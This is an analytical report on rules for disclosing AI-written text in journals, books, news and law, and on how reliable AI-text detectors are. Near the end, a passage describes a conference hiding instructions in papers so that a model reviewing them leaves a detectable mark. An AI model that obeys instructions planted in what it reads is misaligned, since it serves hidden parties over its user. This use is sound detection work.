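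The requirement to disclose translation seems harder to justify. Translation can introduce errors, so it is fair to want to know about it. But disclosing it exposes authors to the bias that worries Hosseini and colleagues, while an author whose model wrote the whole introduction may disclose nothing. Mohapatra and Pruthi rate disclosing translation only as "recommended" and suggest hiding disclosures of language help until reviewers have finished.

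### How much use goes undisclosed

Outside computer science, few authors disclose AI use. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), from Peking University, searched the full text of research papers for disclosures. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) did the same for engineering articles, with every match confirmed by reading it. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied the JAMA Network, which has required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026).

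| Papers | What authors had to do | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 research papers since 2023 | Varied; 70% of journals had AI policies | 0.1% |
| Engineering articles outside Elsevier, 2025 | Varied by publisher | 1.3% |
| Engineering articles at Elsevier, 2025 | Include a separate declaration | 7.0% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 | Answer questions on submission | 3.3% |
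| BMJ submissions, 2024 | Answer questions on submission | 5.7% |

Asking for a specific declaration seems to help. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 engineering articles that disclosed AI use, probably because it tells authors to put a separate statement in the manuscript. But asking isn't enough, since the medical journals asked every author directly and disclosure rates were still low. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network's disclosure rate did rise over the period, from 1.71% to 5.97%.

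The size of the gap between AI use and disclosure depends on which figures are compared. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that only one in 40 papers suspected of AI use includes a disclosure. AlFayyad and colleagues' 5.7% disclosure rate is also far below the 28% to 76% rates of AI use reported in earlier studies. But surveys often ask whether researchers use AI at all, and those who do may not use it on every paper.

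Disclosure rates are better compared with estimates of AI use based on the text itself. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an estimate that AI models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts added in 2024 to PubMed, a database of medical research. Compared with BMJ's 5.7% disclosure rate for the same year, this would mean that somewhat under half of AI users disclosed it, which is far more than one in 40. However, the figures cover different journals, and 13.5% is a minimum, so the true share could be much lower.

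Physics World reports that the Peking University study also found AI use to be about as common in journals with disclosure policies as in journals without them. The article takes this as a sign that authors are ignoring the policies. The 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers do suggest that, but the similar levels of use don't, because authors could all obey a disclosure rule without using AI any less. The study discloses "extensive use of AI tools".

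Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear the consequences or because they don't know what they need to disclose. The BMJ researchers mention both deliberate omission and uncertainty. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a small sample in which about 80% of disclosing authors reported using AI for proofreading and editing, and only 3.5% for generating text. It compares these figures with surveys of how researchers use AI and concludes that authors are more willing to disclose uncontroversial uses.

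Authors who submitted manuscripts to JAMA Network journals were more likely to disclose AI use if the corresponding author came from a country where English isn't an official language. Manuscripts that the journals rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were also more likely to contain a disclosure than those the journals accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may have counted disclosure against a manuscript, or weaker papers may have been written with AI more often. Authors deciding whether to disclose can't tell which explanation is right, so they have some reason to fear that disclosure will hurt their chances.

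Disclosure can also protect an author. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that someone who declared her AI use in advance has a record to show if a detector later leads a conference to accuse her of using more. Perlis, who edits *JAMA*'s AI channel, sees a benefit in asking authors about AI use even if no reader looks at the answer, because the question makes them think briefly about their responsibility for the whole paper. This benefit depends on authors stopping to answer the question, which they may not have done for 95 ICLR submissions.

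## Disclosure rules in books, news and law

Book publishers have a reason to ask about AI that forums don't, because they are buying a copyright. US courts and the Copyright Office hold that machine-generated text can't be copyrighted because it has no human author. A publisher that unknowingly buys an AI-generated novel may therefore be unable to stop anyone from copying it. News organisations worry more about errors, and legislators about people being misled on public affairs. All three have written rules about AI text, but the rules differ on what a writer must declare and who sees it.

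### What authors and publishers owe each other

In a standard book contract, the author makes a legally binding promise that the text is original to them. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, guidance from an American writers' association in April 2026, explains that "original" means the same here as in copyright law. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of AI text and the author hasn't said so, the publisher may be able to end the contract. An author who takes a whole plot or cast of characters from a model may also break the promise, even if they wrote every sentence themselves.

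Authors may also have to disclose AI-generated text to the government. The Authors Guild warned in its May 2026 update to its advice that knowingly hiding AI-generated content in a copyright application can be fraud on the Copyright Office. This legal duty affects only people who register a copyright, and readers may never see the form.

*Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers* (Publishers Weekly, 2026) reports that the Guild first published its advice in February 2024 and calls the new version "guidelines, not rules". The Guild mainly recommends that people who claim to be the author write the words themselves. It generally accepts using AI for research and outlining, but says writers should put any facts or ideas they take from a model into their own voice.

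An earlier version, the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors*, gives more detail about what to tell readers. It advises authors to disclose AI use if an appreciable amount of AI text remains with little revision, or if they followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters. They can do so in the byline, the front matter or the acknowledgements. They don't need to disclose using AI for brainstorming or copyediting. Under this advice, Ruth could make a model's draft her own work by rewriting it thoroughly. LessWrong, however, asks authors to put anything a model drafted in a marked block, however much they change it.

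In April 2026 the Authors Guild also released a contract clause on authors' use of AI. According to the wording quoted on Kill Zone Blog (2026), a site run by thriller writers, the author must disclose any AI-generated text and may include no more than "a de minimis/5%" amount, so the two sides have to choose between a trifling amount and a fixed share. The fixed share would probably allow more AI text, since 5% of an 80,000-word novel is 4,000 words, or a whole chapter.

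The Authors Guild wants publishers to make promises in return. Its clauses say publishers may not edit a manuscript substantially with AI, beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, or upload it to a consumer chatbot without the author's written permission. The Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) covers the use of AI-text detectors and how to handle undisclosed AI use. It begins with many authors' fear of being falsely accused, and notes that publishers have already cancelled several books. The Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes this guidance as partly about publishers' openness about their own AI use.

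Authors have some reason to ask for that openness. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, says every major publisher now uses AI in its normal business, if not in editing and design. Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses detection software, and Friedman guesses that many others use it without saying so.

Few publishers have rules as exact as the Guild's clause. The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing's AI problem leave authors* (2026) reports that most big houses rely on trust and expect writers to be open. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that the Canadian publisher Coach House Books asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material because it doesn't consider detection tools reliable. Publishers may also have a commercial reason to stay vague.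 An article carried by To Vima suggests that they don't want to lose income if readers of fantasy and science fiction turn out to be happy with AI-assisted books.

Vague rules are hard on honest authors. A novelist who had a model suggest a subplot can't tell whether her publisher would want to know, and she might lose the deal by asking.

### A mark for human-written books

Since January 2025 the Guild has also run a certification scheme called Human Authored, which lets authors put a seal on the cover. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that the Guild opened the scheme to non-members in 2026. The Guild agrees with critics that AI-generated books should carry the label instead, and since 2023 it has lobbied for a law requiring this. In the meantime, it offers the seal to members who want to set their work apart.

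The Authors Guild's Human Authored seal means that people wrote the text, apart from a trifling amount. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows software to edit roughly at the level of individual words. A spellchecker is acceptable, but a tool that rewrites full sentences makes the book ineligible. An author may have a model suggest the title or compile the index. The seal certifies only the text, but an author may not put it on an AI-generated cover.

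The use of AI for planning has caused the most trouble. Until May 2026, the terms said that using AI for brainstorming or outlining didn't disqualify a book. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* says the Guild removed both words from the definition after authors complained, because a detailed outline can replace the author's own creativity. The Guild now accepts outlining only "at a very high level". It says that using AI to develop plot and characters falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even though the definition still covers only the text.

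This definition is hard to apply. A commenter on Kill Zone Blog has drafted over 97,000 words of a historical thriller and uses the chatbot Kimi to look for plot holes, check the characters for consistency and recommend improvements. The words are the writer's own, so the book seems to meet the definition. Whether it meets the definition's purpose depends on how many of Kimi's ideas ended up in the plot, which the writer may not remember and no one else can find out.

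Other countries' schemes differ. Almost 3,000 members of the Writers' Union of Canada can now certify books as Human Authored. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) says members may use AI for research and outlining. So two books labelled Human Authored may have followed different rules. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

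The Guild doesn't check the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. Authors sign an agreement and prove their identity, and non-members pay $10 a title. Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that every book contract relies on unverified promises too. It adds that misusing the seal breaches the contract and infringes the trademark, and that an author who does so may have to pay significant damages.

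The reply is good but incomplete. Honest and dishonest authors pay the same $10 fee, so only the threat of punishment can make the seal informative in the way Spence's model describes. Suppose the seal would earn a dishonest author $500 in extra sales, and being caught would cost her $20,000 in damages and legal fees. Cheating then pays only if her chance of being caught is below 2.5%. That is a much stronger deterrent than a forum has, but without a reliable test, her chance of being caught might be lower than that.

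### What Amazon asks and who sees the answer

Authors self-publish most AI-generated books through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). NPR's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) reports that since 2023 Amazon has required everyone who publishes there to state whether the content is AI-generated.

Amazon says authors must declare AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Text, images and translations are AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if the author then edited them substantially. Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it.

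The distinction depends on who produced the first draft, so it can treat similar books differently. An author who rewrites most of a model's draft must declare it. Another author can write a rough draft, have a model improve every sentence, and declare nothing, although her book may contain fewer of her own words than the first author's. LessWrong's rule would apply to her because it counts heavy editing by a model as AI output.

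The declaration goes to Amazon, which did not show it to buyers, according to the Guild's earlier guide. The Guild hoped this would change. Such a rule can help a shop manage its catalogue, but it doesn't help a customer choose between a human-written romance and an AI-generated one. It may also be easier to obey because buyers don't see the answer, so an author who answers truthfully loses no readers.

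### Two novels and the advice to stay silent

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and stopped selling it in Britain, where it had come out the previous autumn. A New York Times reporter had approached Hachette with evidence that the book appeared to be AI-generated, and Hachette announced its decision later that day. It said the decision followed "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that Hachette made no definitive statement on the claims.

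Ballard told the newspaper that she hadn't used AI to write the novel, but that someone she had hired to edit it had. If this is true, a duty to disclose could not have worked, because she didn't know about the AI use. Friedman also worries about freelance editors and other service providers who use AI without telling their clients. A commenter on Kill Zone Blog describes a friend who paid thousands of dollars for an edit that turned out to have been done by an AI program, and then had to correct its errors. Authors can protect themselves a little by having editors promise in writing not to generate text. As things stand, the author makes the promise to the publisher, so she will probably bear the loss.

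The German publisher Rowohlt has cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, due in spring 2027, because of undisclosed use of generative AI. Rowohlt's view is that hiding such use undermines authorship, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. It is unclear whether Rowohlt would have published the same book if the AI use had been declared. *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) by SmarterArticles describes the collapse in July 2026 of a reported $2.4 million deal for the debut novelist Jerry Falade, after his agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI.

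The same Entangled Text article describes the opposite advice from Coral Hart, a romance author who told the Guardian that authors who use AI should not disclose it. She said she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, or roughly one every two days. An earlier New York Times profile reported about 200 books under 21 pen names.

Hart's advice may serve the interests of authors in her position. Readers penalise disclosed AI use, and a self-published author has made no promise of originality to a publisher. If she publishes under many pen names, exposure under one needn't damage the others. She could also follow the advice and still obey Amazon's rule by disclosing her AI use to the company but not to her readers.

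That advice is terrible for an author with a publisher. She has signed a warranty, she usually publishes under one name, and the cases above suggest that exposure can get a book canceled at any stage. The Guild recommends that she disclose her AI use early and get permission for it in her contract.

Hart's advice also has a cost for other authors, because hidden AI use weakens readers' trust in unlabelled books.

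### What newsrooms require

News organisations employ their writers, so they can make rules about how staff work as well as what they disclose. In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content, and to treat its output as "unvetted source material". In 2024 the New York Times said it didn't use AI to write articles. It also adopted the principle that it should tell readers how it made any piece that relied substantially on generative AI.

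Some editors have since moved away from disclosure. In September 2025, the media newsletter Status reported that Business Insider had allowed its journalists to use AI for first drafts and would probably not tell readers. The reasoning is that journalists remain responsible for their stories, as they would with any other tool.

The best-known dispute began in Cleveland in February 2026. Chris Quinn, who edits the Plain Dealer, wrote in a column that a job applicant had withdrawn after learning how the newsroom used AI. Some of its reporters gather the facts and hand their notes to a specialist, who produces a draft with AI. Editors then review the draft, and the reporter has the final say. Quinn said this gave reporters about an extra day a week for reporting.

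This is version D with much better raw material. Newspapers also used to do something similar, when reporters phoned in their notes to a rewrite desk and a colleague wrote the story. Readers of a council report mainly want to know what the council decided, and a reporter who attends one more meeting a week may serve them better than one who spends that time polishing her own sentences.

Clara Collier's point about outlines applies here too. A reporter who writes up her own notes may notice, while she can still call someone, that she never asked why a vote was postponed. A colleague on the rewrite desk would have asked her about it, but a model may produce the story without flagging the gap. The risk is small for a report on a road closure but serious for an investigation.

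Readers seldom see a notice of AI use, whatever newsroom policies require. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues, used the detector Pangram to check 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers. Pangram classified around 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on subjects such as weather. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed any use of AI.

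Some of the other 95 may have broken no rule, because their newspapers may require no notice or require one only when no person checked the text. So the audit is strong evidence that readers aren't told about AI use, but weaker evidence that journalists break their newspapers' rules.

Russell and colleagues found that opinion pieces at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. Many of the writers were guests, such as politicians and business leaders, who don't work under a newsroom's staff rules. AI-generated text is a bigger problem for readers in opinion pieces than in news, because they can often check a news report against another paper, but they read an opinion piece to learn what its author thinks.

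### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the "deployers" of an AI system to disclose that a text is artificially generated or manipulated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

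There is a large exemption. Publishers needn't disclose anything if the text satisfies two conditions:

- It has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control".
- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Text that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes is exempt too.

A publisher must meet both conditions, review and responsibility. A company that lets software post market news overnight without review fails the first, even if it accepts responsibility for every word. If a volunteer checks AI-generated posts for an anonymous website, the site may meet the review condition, but it fails the second if nobody accepts responsibility for the posts. An ordinary newspaper meets both whenever an editor reads the article before publication.

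Under the exemption, most of the undisclosed articles in an audit like Russell's would probably be legal in Europe, provided somebody had read them. The Plain Dealer's method would also need no notice. The law therefore helps against sites that publish AI text without supervision, but does little for readers who want to know who chose the words.

The Act doesn't say how thorough the review must be, so skimming a page and checking each figure could both count as review. Editors also miss things even when they try. The New York Times had editors when it published an AI-generated summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in December 2025, partly addressed this problem by asking publishers that rely on the exemption to record who approved the text, when, and what their review process was. Such a record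 can't prove that a reviewer was careful, but it lets regulators identify and question the person who approved the text.

Article 50(2) separately requires companies that make AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would give companies more time to do this for systems already on the market. It did not propose changing the publishers' duty.

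Article 50(4) doesn't cover fiction, because a horror novel doesn't inform the public on matters of public interest. So the law would not have required Rowohlt or its author to put a notice in the German edition. Rowohlt enforced its own, stricter standard.

### China and the United States

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text on any subject and have no exemption for human review. Many AI services must add a visible label at the beginning, end or middle of the text they generate, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A service can leave out the visible label if the user asks, but it must first explain the user's own duty to label, and must keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it.

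Platforms then check the posts and label them according to the strength of the evidence. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only other traces of AI generation.

Grading the labels by evidence is sensible because it tells readers how sure the platform is, and Western platforms could copy it. It is harder to apply to text than to images. When someone pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a post, the file's metadata doesn't come with it, so the platform has to depend on the user's honesty or on a detector.

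The United States has no general law of this kind. California's AI Transparency Act, the best-known state law on labelling, covers images, video and audio but not text. Two narrower Californian laws do cover text. One, from 2019, forbids people to use an automated account to sell something or influence a vote while misleading others about the account's artificial identity. It doesn't apply to any version of Ruth's page, because she posts the page herself.

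The other law has, since January 2025, required health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical condition to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is like the European one, except that the reviewer must be trained to notice mistakes. That seems an improvement where mistakes are dangerous, but it would be hard to copy in journalism because journalists aren't licensed.

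In early 2026, New York legislators introduced a bill that would require a human to review news substantially composed by AI before it is published. The news would still have to carry a notice that AI was used, even after that review. The Authors Guild has endorsed a federal bill, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act.

### The five versions under four rules

Suppose Ruth becomes a paid columnist in an EU country, later self-publishes her columns as a book in the United States, and also posts them on a Chinese platform. All four of the main rules could then apply to the same page about the night bus.

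| Version | Human Authored mark | Declare to Amazon? | EU notice? | Chinese label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unaided | Eligible | No | No | No |
| B: proofread by a model | Eligible if the model only corrects errors | No | No | Probably not |
| C: dictated, then tidied | Probably not eligible | Probably not | No, if she reads it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Unclear |
| D: six points, expanded and edited | Not eligible | Yes | No, on the same conditions | Yes |
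| E: posted unread | Not eligible | Yes | Yes, unless an editor reviews it | Yes |

The rules disagree most about C and D. The Human Authored mark depends on the wording, so it probably excludes C, where the model rearranged Ruth's sentences, although nearly every thought and most of the words came from her. Amazon's rule depends on who created the content, which in C was Ruth. For D, Amazon and China require a declaration however carefully she edits, but European law requires none once she has reviewed the page and the site has accepted editorial responsibility, even if she barely changed a word.

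None of the four rules depends on whether the passenger figure is true. Ruth must tell Amazon if a model wrote up her two weeks of passenger counts, but she can put a seal on the eight-minute rant.

Version E shows an odd feature of the European exemption. Ruth needs a notice if she posts the page to her own professional blog without reading it, but no notice is needed if she sends it to the news site and an editor there reads and publishes it. The editor can cut the claim about sixty passengers if it looks doubtful, so the public gains some protection from errors. But the editor can't know whether Ruth believes the third paragraph, and readers will still see it under her name. If she were still a hospital porter writing in her spare time, she would probably have no obligations under the law, because personal, non-professional use doesn't make her a deployer.

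## Whether undisclosed AI writing can be proved

Most disclosure rules rely on writers to report their own AI use, so a publisher or forum that wants to catch false reports needs other evidence, usually from an AI-text detector. The best detectors now very rarely mistake purely human text for AI-generated text. But they miss a lot of text from some models and do poorly on pages that a person and a model wrote together.

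### How a detector reaches a verdict

For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built detectors in the usual way. They had models rewrite scientific abstracts published years before ChatGPT, then trained a small language model to give the rewrites high scores and the originals low ones. The training doesn't specify which clues to use, but vocabulary seems to matter a great deal. A detector trained on one model's rewrites tended to catch another's if the two models favoured similar words.

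A detector labels a text as AI-written if its score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts missed. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses. Nakajima and Mizuno set each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on human abstracts the detector hadn't seen. For longer texts, Pangram scores segments separately before it gives an overall label, as Russell and colleagues explain in their audit of newspapers.

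The chance that a particular flag is wrong depends on both rates and on how many of the texts are AI-written. Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 manuscripts through a detector that catches 95% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | 100 are AI-written | 10 are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written manuscripts flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Human manuscripts flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |

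With only ten AI-written manuscripts, the same detector is wrong about half of the authors it flags.

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. If ten of the 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written and the detector catches 95% of them, a flagged manuscript has about a 1 in 100 chance of being human. That is still very good, but it is a hundred times worse than veryfineprint thinks. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger mistakes the false positive rate for the chance that a flagged text is human.

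*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes that the false positive rate is higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. If 1% of human-written essays are falsely flagged and the errors are independent, an applicant who writes five essays has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

### Tests on human and AI text

Companies that sell AI detectors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero on a mixture of subjects. Independent tests support much of this, at least for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

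*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and on versions of them written by four AI models, according to Chicago Booth. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a research brief from the University of Chicago's BFI, so it matters a lot which detector an editor uses. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of texts from recent models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second.

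Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram a harder test. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written. The researchers also tested it on rewrites by 23 models, which had reduced abstracts to their key points and then expanded those points back into abstracts. Depending on the model, Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites fully human. The company retired that version in September 2026, and the newer one may do better.

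New models are a problem for any trained detector. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a company's earlier models, the detectors caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 newer models, but only 26.6% and 3.8% of rewrites by the other two. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the rewrites, but also flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human-written abstracts, but missed a third of the rewrites by the model that was hardest to detect.

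A flag from a good detector is fairly strong evidence that a model produced some of the wording. A "human" result is much weaker evidence that a model produced none of it, so it isn't enough for an author to clear her name or for a publisher to certify a book as human-written.

### Text that a person and a model both wrote

Many conferences let reviewers use a model to polish a peer review but not to write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. The researchers took reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had several models polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers.

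| How the review came about | Pangram says "AI" | GPTZero says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors can also label a text "Mixed", but they use the label differently. Pangram labeled about 75% of the polished reviews human and 22% mixed, while GPTZero labeled about 10% human and 86% mixed. Pangram labeled only 5.8% of the expanded reviews "Mixed", although a person had supplied their main points. It would probably label version D of Ruth's page "AI", however carefully she had edited her claims.

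Mixed text is hard to identify partly because the clues are weaker. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that models leave a recognisable style when they write a text but not when they edit one. Some rules, such as Amazon's, also depend on who wrote the first draft, which a program can't determine from the final text.

Even the writer may not know how much the model did. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes add new content when asked only to polish a review, particularly if they can also see the paper. The detector Pangram labelled more of those reviews "AI". A reviewer could sincerely say that a model had only corrected her English, and the detector could still be right that the model had done more.

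Some tools now estimate how much AI editing a text has had. EditLens, which Pangram sells as part of its detector, learned from how far edited texts had moved from their human originals. One version gives a score and treats anything below 0.16 as human, anything above 0.63 as AI-generated, and the rest as edited. *MixDetect* (2026) works word by word and separates two quantities:

overall AI editing = share of the text edited × how heavily it was edited

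If a model rewrote 20% of Ruth's page at an intensity of 0.9, multiplying the two gives 0.18. Changing 90% of the page at an intensity of 0.2 gives the same result. The first page might contain an invented paragraph, while the second might just have tidier sentences, so an editor would want both the percentage and the intensity.

### Writers whose first language isn't English

A 2023 study cited by Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native speakers. Many detectors of that period looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words.

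That finding is a poor guide to the best current tools. The 5,000 human abstracts came from *PNAS*, whose authors come from many countries. If non-native speakers had written just 500 of them and Pangram had flagged a tenth of those, it would have made 50 errors instead of one. This evidence is indirect, because published abstracts are more polished than student essays.

The greater risk to non-native speakers now probably comes from the help they use. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero also mislabelled some human reviews translated by a model, at rates similar to those for polished reviews. A detector that treats everyone's unaided writing equally can still flag more non-native than native speakers if more of them have a model fix their English.

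### Whether experienced readers can tell

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) asked people to judge whether AI wrote non-fiction articles and to explain their decisions. Those who rarely used language models did badly and were too confident. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with models was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The researchers chose these five for their high scores, so most regular users are probably worse.

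SmarterArticles describes a less encouraging experiment with detective fiction. Researchers showed 119 people pairs of excerpts, one by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other a rewrite by GPT-4.1. People picked the right one 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while simple programs trained on the same novels scored 93% to 98%. The blog concludes that editors who say they can "just tell" are describing their intuition. That goes too far, because the experiment didn't test editors, the excerpts were only about 100 words long, and readers had 90 seconds.

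The reliability of an accusation based on a reader's impression therefore depends heavily on the reader. Overconfident readers are the most likely to make such accusations. An editor can test her accuracy on texts of known origin before she relies on her own impressions.

### Two withdrawn novels

In July 2026, Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, after fourteen publishers had bid for it. The agents told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Falade, a graduate student in Texas, denies the accusations and calls them racially motivated, according to a news report carried by To Vima.

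Falade says he used a model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body, but not for writing. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. SmarterArticles reports that the agency ran no detector because it had found his explanation convincing, and that it later indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade also says that a journalist ran the manuscript through detection software, which counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y". These counts mean little without the same counts from comparable thrillers written by people.

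*In July, Publishing Deals Took a Walk on The Dark Side* (Gillespie, 2026) reports that one editor who had bid for the book read all of it and saw only the usual flaws of a first novel. This doesn't settle much either, because readers vary widely in their ability to recognize AI writing. Nobody has publicly shown that a model wrote the book.

The second case, in November 2026, did begin with a detector. The agent Sara O'Keefe was selling *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, when a British publisher told her that Pangram had flagged some of its text as AI-generated. O'Keefe dropped the author and began undoing the deals already agreed. In a letter to colleagues, reposted by Kathleen Schmidt, O'Keefe says that the author had shown her 11 drafts and a notebook of plans. Two other detectors had classified portions of the book as human-written. The author said she had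 used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but had not used a language model for her prose. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports her public denial, citing her drafts, handwritten notes and research.

Detectors often disagree. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. The two clean results therefore don't refute the flag, though they are still some evidence against it.

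O'Keefe's letter doesn't say how much of the novel Pangram flagged, and the amount matters. A 100,000-word novel contains about 285 passages the length of Saha and colleagues' reviews. If a model had polished all of them and Pangram mislabelled 3.1% of them as AI-written, it would flag about nine passages. An editor could fairly find that worrying, but 200 flagged passages would be a very different result.

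### What drafts can prove

Many writers were outraged that a detector's score outweighed 11 drafts. Friedman (2026) explains in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* why the drafts might not help prove that a person did the work. A writer can give a model all of her notes and chapters, then ask it to fix a plot hole, find a better ending and improve the pacing. She will have plenty of drafts, and they will have made the model more useful. People who imagine AI writing as one prompt producing a finished novel will still take those drafts as proof.

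Drafts can even count against an author. Friedman reports that Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel.

Drafts seem to be only weak evidence that an author wrote without AI, but they are some evidence. Suppose 90% of authors who wrote without AI could produce 11 drafts and a notebook, as could 60% of those who used it heavily. If an agent thought an author was equally likely to belong to either group, seeing the drafts should raise her estimate that the author wrote alone from 50% to 60%. If the author had no drafts, her estimate should fall to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how lacking drafts can hurt an author more than having them helps.

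A continuous editing history is better evidence than a set of finished drafts because it shows sentences changing as the author works, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from. An author who admits to some AI use can share her conversations with the AI, which show what she asked for and what she got. Asking an author about particular passages can reveal that she never read them. This works less well when she has read the text, as Ruth has read version D, or when a novelist has forgotten why she wrote a sentence three years ago.

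In a few settings, organisers can arrange for better evidence in advance. Saha and colleagues describe how the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. A model that read a paper would leave a recognisable mark in its review, and the organisers could calculate how often the mark would appear by chance. This works only when the person checking the text also supplied the material for it, so it wouldn't help a publisher check a novel.

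### A label, a question or a punishment

These error rates are good enough for labels that authors can dispute, such as those on the EA Forum. A writer who is mislabeled loses some readers until she gets the label removed. The label should describe only how the wording looks, because that is all the detector measured.

A detector's flag also justifies asking the author, even when it has only an even chance of being right. Friedman suggests that an editor might say she can tell AI was involved and would "like to understand how you used it". That wording assumes the detector is correct, so it would be fairer to show the author the flagged passages and ask how she wrote them. According to Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), writers who say they were falsely accused are left wondering what triggered the result. Falade says nobody asked him anything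 before the rumours spread.

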